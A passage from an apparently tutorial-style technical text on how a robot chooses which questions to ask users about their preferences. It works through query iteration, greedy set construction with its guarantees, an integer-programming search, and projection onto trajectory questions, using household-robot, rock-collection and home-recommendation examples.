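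Together, the two inequalities also show that applying T never lowers a set's EUS or EPU. A robot can therefore start with any set of policies and apply T repeatedly until the EUS stops rising. Viappiani and Boutilier call this *query iteration*. In the example with five products, one starting pair has an EUS of 0.521. Applying T once gives a pair with an EUS of 0.654, and applying it again gives the best pair, at 0.674.

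Query iteration suits a planning robot because each round takes only k planning runs, one for each option, and the robot never has to list the policies. On a set of 187 products, exact search with EUS took 405 seconds and query iteration took 0.15 seconds.

Viappiani and Boutilier found that the iteration usually stops after a few rounds, but where it stops depends on where it starts. The worst case is a set that contains only the best single plan. If the household robot offers E and E, it learns nothing from the user's choice, so the question has an EVOI of zero and E is still the best plan after either answer. The iteration then stops, because this set is a *fixed point*, meaning that T leaves it unchanged.

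A weak guarantee holds even in this case. If no plan has a negative value, a fixed point with k options has at least 1/k of the highest possible EUS, or half for a choice between two. Offering E twice meets this bound, with an EUS of 3.25 out of a possible 5.25 (62%), but the robot would get the same 3.25 without asking anything.

Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this problem by choosing a better starting set. The robot starts with the best single plan. It then draws a reward candidate at random from its belief and adds the best plan for that candidate if it is strictly better under that candidate than every plan already in the set. It repeats this step until the set has k plans. This starting set has a higher EUS than the best single plan, and T cannot lower the EUS, so the iteration cannot end at the repeated plan.

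The iteration can still stop too early. Suppose the household robot starts with E and draws the kitchen candidate, so it adds A. A user who cares about the kitchen would pick A, and the others would pick E. If the user picks E, the best plan is D, which is worth 4 on average against 3.67 for E. T therefore turns the pair into D and A. Both plans are worth 0 to users who care about the study or the hall, so these users have no preference. Cohn, Singh and Durfee assume that users settle ties by picking the first option, which here is D. The best plan after each choice is then the plan the user chose, so the iteration stops at D and A, with an EVOI of 0.75 instead of the possible 2. If these users picked A instead, T would replace A with M and the robot would find the best pair.

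An easy remedy is to run query iteration several times and keep the set with the highest EUS. In this example, the robot finds the best pair whenever it draws the leak candidate for its starting set, which happens a quarter of the time. After ten runs, the chance of never having drawn it is about 6%. Viappiani and Boutilier also use EUS to build a set one option at a time. This method has a much better guarantee.

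### The conditions behind the result

Both theorems are about a single question, and Cohn, Singh and Durfee show that theirs fails for a sequence of questions. Both theorems also assume that the user always picks the option that is best for them. When users make mistakes, the best set to recommend may no longer be the best question, though how much the robot loses depends on the kind of mistakes.

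The restriction to a finite set of decisions is less serious. An MDP with finitely many states, actions and steps has only finitely many deterministic policies. For infinite sets, *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proved that, for a choice between two options whose features can vary continuously, a pair with the highest EUS is also a best question. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended this to choices among more than two options and to general beliefs. One of its test problems was to find settings that make a computer animation look like fire, by asking a person which of two animations looks more realistic. The settings can take infinitely many values, but the program can still choose its question by maximising the EUS.

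A bigger gap is that neither theorem accounts for how hard a question is to answer. The only measure of effort is the number of answers, so all two-answer questions count as equally easy. "Shall I repair the leak or tidy the rooms?" is easy only because these two plans have short descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that full policies may be too large and complex for people to reason about, which would explain why earlier work on robots did not ask people to compare them.

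A simpler question may be just as good. "Do you care about the leak?" leads the robot to D after a "yes" and to M after a "no", so it has the same EPU of 5.25 as the choice between the two plans. The theorem guarantees only that no question is more valuable than the best choice between policies. A robot can therefore use the best policy question to find out what it needs to learn, even if it then asks for that information in another way. Cohn's dissertation takes this approach, treating the best choice between decisions as the question the agent would ask if it could, and using it as a target for choosing among the questions the agent can ask.

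## Building a nearly optimal question without listing every policy

The household robot can compare all 15 pairs of its six plans, but an MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has about 2 × 10³⁵ possible sets of three policies. With m policies, the number of possible k-response policy questions grows roughly as the kth power of m, and m grows exponentially with the number of states. Using EUS instead of EPU reduces the computation needed to score each question, but not the number of questions.

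Price and Messinger showed that finding the best set is NP-complete in k, so no known algorithm is fast in every case once k can be large. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that k is usually small because people cannot comfortably compare many options. The number of policies is the harder problem for a planning robot.

### Adding one policy at a time

Viappiani and Boutilier proposed a greedy method, which builds the question one option at a time:

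1. Start with the best single policy under the belief.
2. Find the policy that would raise the EUS of the set most, and add it.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set has k policies.

The household robot starts with E, which has an expected value of 3.25. It then works out what each of the other plans would add, using the higher of the two plans' values under each reward candidate:

| Plan added to E | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | EUS | Gain |
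|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (B and C are similar) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.75 | 0.5 |
| M | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.75 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

The robot adds D and stops with an EUS of 4.5, which is 86% of the 5.25 it would get from M and D. It misses the best pair because it never removes a plan it has already chosen. If the robot may offer three plans, it adds M next and reaches 5.25, while the best three plans (M, D and any single-room plan) have an EUS of 5.5. E then adds nothing, since every user prefers M or D to it, but it still takes up one of the three answers.

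The same thing happens with Viappiani and Boutilier's four laptops. The greedy method starts with a balanced laptop, adds the one with the best battery and reaches an EUS of 0.8, although the two extreme laptops would give 1.

The household robot loses nothing by asking about E and D if it replans after the answer, since that pair's EPU of 5.25 is the highest possible. It can also improve the pair before asking by applying the operator T, which takes two planning runs and turns E and D into M and D. Viappiani and Boutilier suggest starting query iteration from the greedy set in this way, since the result can't be worse than the greedy set.

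### Diminishing returns

When users answer without mistakes, the greedy method is guaranteed to build a nearly optimal question because EUS is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding a policy never lowers the EUS. Submodular means that a policy never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it.

Both properties follow from a formula for the gain. Let b(r) be the value of the best policy already on offer to a user with reward r. Adding a policy π to the set raises the EUS by

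gain(π) = Σ ψ(r) max(V(π, r) − b(r), 0)

A user who prefers π to every policy already in the set gains the difference in value, and any other user ignores it and gains nothing. No term in the sum is negative, so EUS is monotone. Enlarging the set can raise b(r) but cannot lower it, so each term either shrinks or stays the same, and EUS is submodular. For example, adding M to a set that contains only D raises the EUS by 2.25. Adding M to a set that contains D and E raises it by only 0.75, because users who care about a room already get 2 points from E and would get 3 from M.

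EPU does not have diminishing returns. If the household robot offers only A, adding C raises the EPU from 3.25 to 4, a gain of 0.75. If it already offers A and B, adding C raises the EPU from 4 to 5, a gain of 1. (Users who are indifferent pick the first option.) With A and B on offer, a user who cares about the hall and a user with a leak both pick A, so the robot can't tell them apart until it adds C. Because one option can increase the gain from adding another, the proof below works for EUS but not directly for EPU.

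### Deriving the guarantee

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy method finds a nearly optimal set for any monotone submodular function. Their argument applies to policy questions as follows.

Let S* be the k-policy set with the highest EUS, and let S be the set the robot has built so far. If the robot added all k policies in S* to S, the EUS would be at least EUS(S*), because EUS is monotone. EUS also has diminishing returns, so adding them all raises it by no more than the sum of what each would add to S alone. So at least one of them adds at least 1/k of the gap between EUS(S) and EUS(S*). The greedy method adds the policy with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.

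The robot takes k steps from an empty set, which we can count as having an EUS of zero. The gap that remains is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, so

EUS(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ] EUS(S*)

where Sₖ is the greedy set. For a choice between two policies, this is 75% of the best EUS. The percentage falls as k grows, towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The same bound holds for EPU, because a set's EPU is at least its EUS and the highest possible EPU equals the highest possible EUS.

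### What the guarantee says about the value of asking

The step from the empty set requires nonnegative values, but the zero point of a reward scale is often arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every value in the household example changes no user's preferences and leads the robot to the same question. But the greedy pair's EUS falls to 1.5 and the best pair's to 2.25, so the ratio drops from 86% to 67%. The theorem's 75% minimum doesn't apply here because many of the values are now negative.

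Adding points to every value raises the ratio without improving the question. If every plan were worth 100 points more, the greedy pair would have over 99% of the best EUS. The 75% guarantee would still hold, but it would ensure only about 79 points. The robot could get 103.25 by carrying out E without asking anything, so the guarantee would not show that the question was useful.

The robot needs to know the question's EVOI, which is how much value asking it adds. In their 2014 summary of the greedy method, Cohn, Singh and Durfee state the factor 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ as a bound on EVOI. This doesn't follow from the bound on EUS, because EUS includes the value the robot would get without asking.

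A different bound on EVOI does follow from the standard greedy argument, if we start counting after the first policy. The EUS of this policy is the value of the best plan without asking, so the gap between it and EUS(S*) is exactly the EVOI of the best question. The robot has k − 1 steps left, and each closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. This gives

EVOI(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹] EVOI(S*)

For a choice between two policies, the greedy question has at least half the EVOI of the best question. The bound holds even if some values are negative, because adding the same number to every value leaves both sides unchanged. Here are the two guarantees for different numbers of answers:

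| Number of answers (k) | Minimum share of the best EUS or EPU | Minimum share of the best EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 56% |
| 4 | 68% | 58% |
| 8 | 66% | 61% |
| Very large | 63% | 63% |

The EVOI bound has lower percentages than the EUS bound, but it is always at least as strong. In the household example, it guarantees an EVOI of at least 1, while the EUS bound guarantees 0.69 (75% of 5.25, minus 3.25).

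Another small example shows that the greedy method can do as badly as this. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates and four plans:

| Plan | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| J | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The best question offers G and H, and every user gets 3 points, for an EVOI of 1. The greedy method starts with F. Adding G, H or J would then raise the EUS to 2.5. Suppose the robot breaks the tie by adding J. If the user picks J, the robot can do no better than J. If the user picks F, the true reward is r2 or r4, and F is still the best plan. The EUS is therefore 83% of the best, but the EVOI is 0.5, which is half of what is possible and well below the 75% that Cohn, Singh and Durfee's wording would imply. The operator T doesn't help, since it leaves F and J unchanged.

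If F were worth 1.5 under every candidate, unlucky tie-breaking could produce a question with an EUS of 2.25 out of a possible 3, which is exactly 75%, and again with half the best EVOI. So neither bound for k = 2 can be raised.

### Finding the next policy with an integer program

Viappiani and Boutilier's version of the greedy method goes through the whole list of options each time it adds one. This is quick for a shop with a few hundred products. But a robot that could check a million policies per second would need almost 13 days for a single pass through the policies of the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions.

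Zhang and colleagues find the next policy by solving an optimisation problem instead of going through the list. The linear program for planning describes a policy by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. Their problem uses the same variables but maximises the gain in EUS.

The maximum in the formula for the gain is hard to handle with a linear program. A linear program can maximise the smaller of two quantities by keeping a variable below both. Maximising the larger would require keeping the variable below one or the other, and linear constraints cannot express "or". Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding a binary variable z(r) for each reward candidate that selects which limit applies. This makes the problem a *mixed integer linear program*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

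Let y(r) be the gain the program counts for a user with reward r, and let L be a large constant. (Textbooks usually call this constant "big M", but M is already the name of a plan.) The program is

maximise Σ ψ(r) y(r)

subject to, for every reward candidate r,

y(r) ≤ Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) − b(r) + L(1 − z(r))

y(r) ≤ L z(r)

z(r) = 0 or 1

and, for every state s′,

Σ x(s′, a′) = δ(s′, s₀) + Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

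with x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The sum in the first constraint is the new policy's value under r. When z(r) = 1, the term with L drops out, so y(r) can be at most the new policy's value minus b(r), the best value already available. The second constraint then limits y(r) only to L, which is too large to matter. When z(r) = 0, the second constraint limits y(r) to zero, and the L term makes the first constraint too loose to matter. For each candidate reward function, the program can therefore count either the difference in value or nothing. Since it maximises the total, it counts the difference only where the new policy is an improvement.

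The last two conditions are the same as in ordinary planning, and ensure that x belongs to a policy the robot can actually follow.

For the MDP with 20 states, 4 actions and four reward candidates, the program has 80 occupancy counts, four gains and four binary variables. The policy it finds can be deterministic, because fixing the binary variables leaves an ordinary linear program, which always has a deterministic policy as a solution.

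In the household example, b(r) is 2 for each room and 7 for the leak once E is in the set. There are 16 ways to set the four binary variables. Setting them all to 0 gives a gain of zero, and the others give these results:

| Candidates with z(r) = 1 | Best plan to add | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | D | 1.25 |
| Leak and one room | D | 0.75 |
| Leak and two rooms | D | 0.25 |
| Leak and all three rooms | E | 0 |
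| All three rooms | M | 0.75 |
| Two rooms | M | 0.5 |
| One room | A, B or C | 0.5 |

The highest value of the objective is 1.25, the gain from adding D. Also setting z(r) = 1 for the kitchen would lower the objective by 0.5, because D scores 2 points less than E there. The user would avoid this loss by picking E, so the program sets z(r) = 0 for the kitchen.

A solver usually doesn't have to try every setting. It can first let each z(r) take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose best value is at least as high as the true one. It then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1, solves the two resulting problems, and repeats the process. The solver can discard a whole group of settings whenever the best value the group could reach is below the gain of a policy it has already found.

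L should be as small as possible while still being at least the largest difference between two policies' values under any one candidate, which is 12 in the household example. If L were a million and the solver set z(r) to one half, the constraints would allow a gain of about 500,000 for that candidate, and the resulting upper limit would be too high for the solver to discard anything.

### Only a few policies can belong to the best set

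The new policy maximises the total value, weighted by the belief, over the candidates with z(r) = 1, so the policy worth offering is the best one for the mean reward of those candidates. For instance, D is the best plan for the leak candidate alone, and M is the best for the three room candidates together.

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends this to the best question. Every policy in a set with the highest EUS is optimal for the mean reward of some subset of the candidates. To see why, take one policy in the set and the candidates under which the user would pick it. If another policy had a higher average value over those candidates, the robot could raise the EUS by offering that one instead. The exception is a policy that no user would pick. It need not be optimal for any subset, but it adds nothing to the set, so replacing it with a policy that is optimal for some subset doesn't lower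 the EUS.

A set of n reward candidates has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets. A robot with four candidates therefore needs to consider at most 15 policies, even if its MDP has a trillion. Each of the six household plans is optimal for some subset, so the theorem doesn't shorten the list in that example.

With few candidate reward functions, a robot can find the best question exactly. Each candidate determines which policy the user would pick, so a choice between two policies splits the candidates into two groups. The robot can go through every possible split, find the best policy for the mean reward of each group, and keep the pair with the highest EUS. Four candidates have seven splits, and in the household example the best one separates the leak from the three rooms. Ten candidates have 511 splits, which take 1,022 planning runs. Twenty candidates take about a million runs, and thirty about a billion.

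Solving the integer program can still take exponential time. Zhang and colleagues state that the time is polynomial in the number of state-action pairs but, in the worst case, combinatorial in the number of reward candidates, because the solver may have to examine most of the 2ⁿ settings of the binary variables. They count k programs for a question with k answers, but the first is the ordinary planning problem and needs no binary variables. The method therefore suits a robot with many states and few reward candidates.

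### The rock-collection test

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on *rock collection*, a version of the standard planning problem Rock Sample. The robot crosses a 5 × 30 grid, starting in the middle of the southern edge. It chooses to move north, north-east or north-west, but with probability 0.05 it moves in a random one of these directions instead. With three moves to choose from in each of the 150 cells, there are about 4 × 10⁷¹ deterministic policies, but the integer program needs only 450 occupancy counts to describe them.

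Rocks lie at random places on the grid, and the robot doesn't know which ones the user wants. The researchers divided the rocks into as many groups as there were reward candidates. Under each candidate, the user wants one group of rocks, and collecting any other rock costs a point. The candidates are equally likely. The experiment used three reward settings:

| Setting | Reward for a wanted rock |
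|---|---|
| 1 | 1 under every candidate |
| 2 | 2 under half the candidates and 1 under the others |
| 3 | 5 under one candidate and 1 under the others |

Setting 3 resembles the household example, in which the leak matters far more than any room. The best two-answer question tests whether the user's reward function is the candidate with the valuable rocks.

The main test used ten candidates and questions with two answers. The researchers compared the greedy question with the best policy question, which they found by enumerating subsets of the candidates as Theorem 2 allows. They also compared it with a simpler method that doesn't need an integer program. This method draws random subsets of the candidates, finds the best policy for the mean reward of each subset, and keeps the question with the highest EUS. They ran it with 10 and with 50 samples.

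The greedy question took much less time to find than any of the others. In all three settings, it had a higher EVOI than the best of 10 samples. In setting 3, it also beat the best of 50 samples and matched the optimal question. Zhang and colleagues explain that a random sample is unlikely to include a policy that collects the few valuable rocks, whereas the integer program searches for such a policy directly.

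In settings 1 and 2, the greedy question had no clear advantage in EVOI over the best of 50 samples. Random sampling can work well when many subsets lead to a useful policy. In the household example, D is the best plan for 7 of the 15 subsets and M for 4 of them, so a random pair of subsets leads to D and M, the best question, about a quarter of the time. Ten random pairs would include it about 94% of the time. The greedy method instead always ends with E and D, unless the robot then applies T.

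The paper reports the optimal question for ten candidates in this test, but later contradicts this by saying that the researchers could compute it only for five. The gap between the greedy and optimal questions was also small with five candidates, and the optimal question took much longer to find.

These results are better than the guarantees. The penalties for unwanted rocks can make some values negative, so the 75% bound on EUS doesn't apply directly, and the bound on EVOI ensures only half of the best possible value. But the researchers designed a small grid so they could compute the optimum, and their simulated users compared whole policies without error. The test is good evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show that a person could answer the resulting questions.

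### Larger problems

The number of reward candidates is the main obstacle to using the integer program on larger problems. If the robot represents a continuous belief with 500 samples, each sample becomes a candidate with its own binary variable. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying policy gradient methods when there are many candidates. These methods improve a policy through repeated small changes to its parameters, so they don't need binary variables. However, they may stop at a policy that isn't the best one to add.

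A weaker guarantee still holds when the search for each new policy is imperfect. If each new policy achieves at least a fraction α of the largest possible gain, each step closes at least α/k of the gap instead of 1/k. For a two-answer question, a policy with 90% of the largest gain guarantees at least 45% of the best EVOI, instead of 50%. The weaker guarantee is also useful with integer programs, because a solver that runs out of time can usually report how far its best policy might be from the optimum, while a policy gradient method can't.

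In the slides for their paper, Zhang and colleagues list a faster greedy method for linearly decomposable rewards as future work. These rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of clean rooms and the amount of water on the floor. The robot then needs only the expected total of each feature under a policy to calculate that policy's value for any candidate reward function.

If the robot does have a list of options, it can speed up the greedy method with *lazy evaluation*. The robot stores the gain it last calculated for each option. Because of diminishing returns, an option's gain can only fall as the set grows, so the stored gain is an upper limit on the current one. To choose the next option, the robot recalculates gains in order, starting with the largest stored gain, and stops when the next stored gain is below the best recalculated one.

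In the household example, the initial stored gains are the plans' expected values. After choosing E, the robot recalculates D's gain, which falls from 3 to 1.25, and then M's, which falls from 2.25 to 0.75. The next highest stored gain is A's, at 1. This is below D's 1.25, so the robot adds D without recalculating the gains for A, B or C.

The savings are much greater when the question offers more options. In Viappiani and Boutilier's 2020 experiments with 81 artificial products, an exact search took 36 seconds to find the best set of three and 289 seconds to find the best set of five. The lazy greedy method took 0.03 and 0.04 seconds. Simulated renters reached the best of 187 flats almost as quickly with greedy questions as with exactly optimised ones.

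A planning robot could combine this method with Theorem 2 by finding the best policies for a few hundred random subsets of the candidates and then running the lazy greedy method on that list. The guarantee would then be relative only to the best question the robot could make from the listed policies, so it would not cover any good policy that the sampling had missed.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh later extended this approach to questions about safety in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020). Their robot doesn't know which side effects its user would accept, and it tries to ask about as few of them as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. They prove that the robot's objectives are *adaptive submodular*, meaning they have diminishing returns even when each choice may depend on earlier answers. In their experiments, the resulting algorithm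 found nearly optimal questions with much less computation than a method guaranteed to find the best ones. Zhang's dissertation of the same year, *Efficiently Finding Approximately-Optimal Queries for Improving Policies and Guaranteeing Safety*, covers both kinds of question.

A related problem arises when a robot learns from recorded experience and a person can label only some of it with rewards. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines which samples the person should label so that the learned policy performs as well as possible. Policy questions have the same aim, but the person answers them by comparing whole policies instead of giving rewards for individual samples.

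## Turning the ideal question into one a person can answer

A policy for the rock-collection grid gives the robot an instruction for each of 150 cells. To choose between two such policies, a person would have to trace the routes they produce, allow for the robot's random slips and weigh up the rocks it would collect on the way. Most of the instructions concern cells that the robot will probably never visit, but someone reading the two lists couldn't easily tell which. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call direct comparison of policies cognitively demanding. Researchers have therefore tried several simpler formats:

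| Format | Example | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "You are in the hall with a mop. What would you do next?" | Where one step will lead |
| Reward bound | "Is a mopped leak worth at least 6 points?" | The worth of one outcome, as a number |
| Trajectory | "Starting here, which of these short routes is more like what you want?" | A few short sequences of events |
| Reward function | "Which of these scoring rules makes the robot behave better?" | The behaviour that each rule produces |

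To answer an action question, the user only has to imagine operating the robot by remote control, which Cohn and colleagues consider natural. But the chosen action is only indirect evidence about the reward, since a user who would start mopping may be worried about the leak or may just want a clean hall.

A question about a reward bound needs only a yes or a no, but few people think of mopping up a leak in points. Regan and Boutilier point out that the robot can rephrase the question as a gamble, like the one about a pill that may cure or kill. Suppose a repaired leak is worth 12 points and an untouched one is worth 0. Instead of asking whether mopping up the leak is worth at least 6 points, the robot can ask whether the user would rather have it mopped up for certain or toss a coin to decide whether it is repaired or left alone.

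People also confuse the reward for a step with the value of what the step makes possible. For example, a user may rate fetching the toolbox highly because it leads to a repair. If the robot records this as a reward for the fetching itself, it may choose a plan that fetches the toolbox and never repairs anything. Comparing trajectories or policies avoids this problem, since the user judges the whole course of events. But trajectories may contain irrelevant detail, such as the robot's route around the furniture. Regan and Boutilier suggest instead showing the user a count of the events that matter, which for the household robot might be "two rooms tidied and the leak mopped once".

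### Asking which reward function works best

Designers often write a reward function, watch what the agent does and adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Alice wants an assistant to buy her cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her assistant first picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant switches to a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Given a new list of flights, the assistant buys a cheap overnight ticket.

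*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. Its response model is

Pr(w | r) ∝ exp(β V(π_w, r))

Here w is the reward function Alice chooses, r is her true reward function, and π_w is the policy the agent follows when it optimises w. The number β is higher for a more reliable designer. Alice is therefore likely to choose a function that leads to behaviour she likes in the environment where she tests it, even if the function leaves something out.

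Her final choice still reveals only which flight she likes best on that list. Mindermann and colleagues have the program offer her a small set of reward functions, so she sometimes has to compare options that are all second best. In the example, the program offers two functions that both ignore layovers. With the first it would buy a $6 flight, and with the second an $8 flight. Alice picks the second, and the program infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

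Asking about reward functions is a more convenient way to ask about policies, because each reward function stands for the policy it produces. The user can compare the resulting behaviour in one familiar environment without reading either policy. Mindermann and colleagues argue that good questions are also easier to find among reward functions than among trajectories, since there are usually far fewer reward functions. Every trajectory the user sees is the best one for some reward function, so it should make more sense than a random one.

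The researchers also designed *feature questions*, in which the program fixes most of the weights in a reward function and asks the user to set the rest. Alice might move a slider for the price of an overnight flight and watch the assistant's choice change. One feature question covers many possible reward functions without listing them.

The researchers tested both formats with simulated users on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and navigating a 10 × 10 grid. They selected questions by how much the answers would reveal about the reward function. This criterion suits an agent that will later work in environments it has not seen. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than inverse reward design with the full set of reward functions. Building each question greedily worked as well as searching through 10,000 random ones.

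Offering more reward functions at once also improved the results, but the researchers concede that they unrealistically assumed people would answer long questions as well as short ones. They did no user study. The method can't learn how much the user cares about something that never appears in the test environment, so a designer who tests the household robot in a house with no leaks can't teach it how much leaks matter.

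### Finding the closest question the user can answer

Calculating the EVOI of every question in an easier format could take too many planning runs. Cohn proposed a shortcut called *wishful query projection*:

1. Find the best policy question, whether or not the user could answer it.
2. For each question the user can answer, calculate how uncertain the robot would still be about which policy the user would have picked.
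3. Ask the question that leaves the least uncertainty.

The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is 0 bits when the robot is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. If q* is the policy question and q is a question the user can answer, the uncertainty that remains on average is the conditional entropy

H(q* | q) = −Σⱼ Pr(j) Σᵢ Pr(i | j) log₂ Pr(i | j)

where j runs over the answers to q and i runs over the policies in q*. The term Pr(i | j) is the probability that a user who gave answer j would have picked policy i.

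In the household example, the best policy question is the choice between D (repair the leak) and M (tidy all three rooms). Suppose that the robot can't ask this directly, and can choose only between "Is it the kitchen or study, or is it the hall or leak?" and "Is it the kitchen?" The calculation is as follows:

| Question | Answer | Probability of answer | Chance the user would pick D | Entropy (bits) |
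|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen or study, against hall or leak? | Kitchen or study | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Hall or leak | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Is it the kitchen? | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| | No | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.92 |

The robot starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty. On average, it would have 0.5 bits left after the first question and 0.69 after the second, the kitchen question, so it asks the first. This is the right choice because the first question has an EVOI of 1.25, compared with 0.75 for the second.

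The entropies would be the same if the robot used the greedy question, "E or D?", as its target, because the same users would pick D.

The saving comes from the second step, which needs no new plan for each answer. The robot only has to predict answers and apply Bayes' rule. Cohn shows how to reduce this work further with the identity

H(q* | q) = H(q | q*) − H(q) + H(q*)

The last term is the same for every q, so the robot can ignore it. To calculate the other two, it needs its original belief and one updated belief for each policy in the target, and it can reuse these for the whole list of questions.

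*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related method that also works for questions of any form. The program finds two policies that could each be the best, then asks the question that reveals the most about how much their values differ. Cohn's method, by contrast, aims to learn only which policy the user prefers.

### From two policies to two short trajectories

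Zhang and colleagues used projection to choose trajectory questions. All the trajectories in a question have the same length and start from the same state, so the user can compare them easily. The robot has to choose both the starting state and the trajectories.

It first divides the reward candidates into groups according to which policy in the target does best under each. It draws one candidate from each group and finds the best policy for that candidate. For every possible starting state, it then simulates a few steps of these policies and calculates how much uncertainty about the target the user's answer would leave. Because the robot's moves are partly random, it averages over several simulations. It picks the state that leaves the least uncertainty and shows the user one trajectory from each policy. (The paper's text has the robot maximise this score, which must be a slip, since the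 score measures the uncertainty that the robot wants to reduce.)

The robot doesn't show trajectories from the target policies themselves, because a policy such as M is a compromise between several candidates and may look unlike anything a particular user would want.

In their response model for trajectories, Zhang and colleagues assume that the user picks the trajectory most similar to what the user would do. They don't assume that the user picks the one that earns the most reward, because a short trajectory may end before it earns any. For example, a robot that has taken three steps towards the leak hasn't repaired it yet. The robot measures the difference between two trajectories by adding up the distances between their positions at each step.

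Suppose the kitchen, the hall, the study and the leak lie in that order along a corridor. The robot draws the kitchen candidate from M's group and the leak candidate from D's. If both trajectories start between the hall and the study, one heads left towards the kitchen and the other right towards the leak. A user who cares about the study picks the trajectory towards the leak, because the study is also to the right. The answer separates the kitchen and hall from the study and leak, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the target. If the trajectories start between the study and the leak, all three rooms are to the left. The answer then shows exactly whether the user would have picked D or M, so the robot chooses this starting point.

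### How well projected trajectory questions worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in the rock-collection domain with 5 and 10 reward candidates. Each question offered two or four trajectories when there were 5 candidates, and two or eight when there were 10. The researchers ran 40 trials for each combination of settings, placing the rocks at random each time.

They compared projection with random questions and two earlier methods: Expected Belief Change, which favors questions whose answers would shift the robot's belief most, and Query by Disagreement, which favors trajectories that are far apart. Finding the best trajectory question was infeasible even on this small grid, so they used the best policy question as an upper limit where they could compute it.

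With two trajectories to choose from, projection achieved a higher EVOI than the other two methods. Its lead was larger when some candidates had more valuable rocks than others, because its target question reflects which candidates are most worth telling apart, while the other methods are designed to learn about the reward in general.

The advantage shrank as the number of answers grew relative to the number of candidates. With four answers and five candidates, almost any sensible question reveals most of what the robot needs to know. With eight answers and ten candidates, all the trajectory questions did much worse than the greedy policy question. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is hard to find eight trajectories from one starting point that are as informative as eight policies.

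Projection took slightly longer than building the greedy policy question, and the two rival methods were faster. The researchers suggest that a few more seconds of computation could be worthwhile if the user gets a simpler, more useful question.

They found similar results in a driving simulation adapted from Abbeel and Ng. There were five candidates for what the user might want:

- to avoid hitting other cars
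- to hit other cars
- to change lanes just before a collision
- to avoid collisions and keep to the left lane
- to avoid collisions and keep to the right lane

With two trajectories per question, projection did as well as the greedy policy question. A good question compares a route that hits another car with one that passes it on either side. Query by Disagreement chose the leftmost and rightmost routes, which are the furthest apart, but choosing between them doesn't show whether the user wants a collision. Expected Belief Change did not strongly favor any route. It did worse than projection when each question had two possible answers but caught up as the number of answers grew.

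These tests favour projection because the simulated users followed the similarity rule exactly and the robot knew the rule. Someone who judged the same trajectories by the rocks collected on each might give different answers, and the robot would misread them.

### Recommending a home by asking about other homes

Cohn's dissertation studies in more detail when projection works, using the example of a program that recommends a home. The program can ask the user to compare two homes, but the homes it can ask about may differ from those it can recommend. For instance, someone moving from Chicago to Boston may find it easier to compare homes in Chicago.

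The best question may even be about homes the user would never choose. In one of Cohn's examples, the program doesn't know whether the user wants to live in a gated community. It can find out by asking the user to compare two unaffordable homes, one gated and one not. If it adds an affordable home to the question, the user will always pick that one, and the question becomes useless. The greedy guarantee requires that adding an option never worsens the score, so it doesn't apply to questions about options the program can't carry out. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for not building trajectory questions greedily.

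For the experiments, Cohn used a standard dataset of 506 Boston suburbs and treated each as a home. The program could recommend one of 15 homes, and the simulated user's value for each home was a weighted sum of its features. Each result is an average over 300 trials.

When Cohn drew both lists of homes at random, projection came closer than any other shortcut to the best question the program could ask, even though the matches were far from perfect. The ideal question's EVOI averaged 0.9, well above that of the best available question. A rival method chose the question that would leave the least uncertainty about which of the 15 homes was best. It did nearly as well when there were few homes to ask about, but fell behind as the list grew. It trailed by more when the program could ask about some of the same homes it could recommend, because projection could then match the ideal question more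 closely.

Cohn also tried using the greedy question as the target. This made almost no difference to the results in any experiment, which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to start from a greedy policy question.

### When the closest match is a poor question

Cohn then added two risky homes to the list of recommendations. Each had one very good feature and one very bad one, with the two features swapped between the homes. Both had a negative expected value, but either could be excellent for the right user, so the ideal question was which of the two the user preferred. However, Cohn made the homes in the available questions almost identical in these two features, so that the answers would reveal little about this preference.

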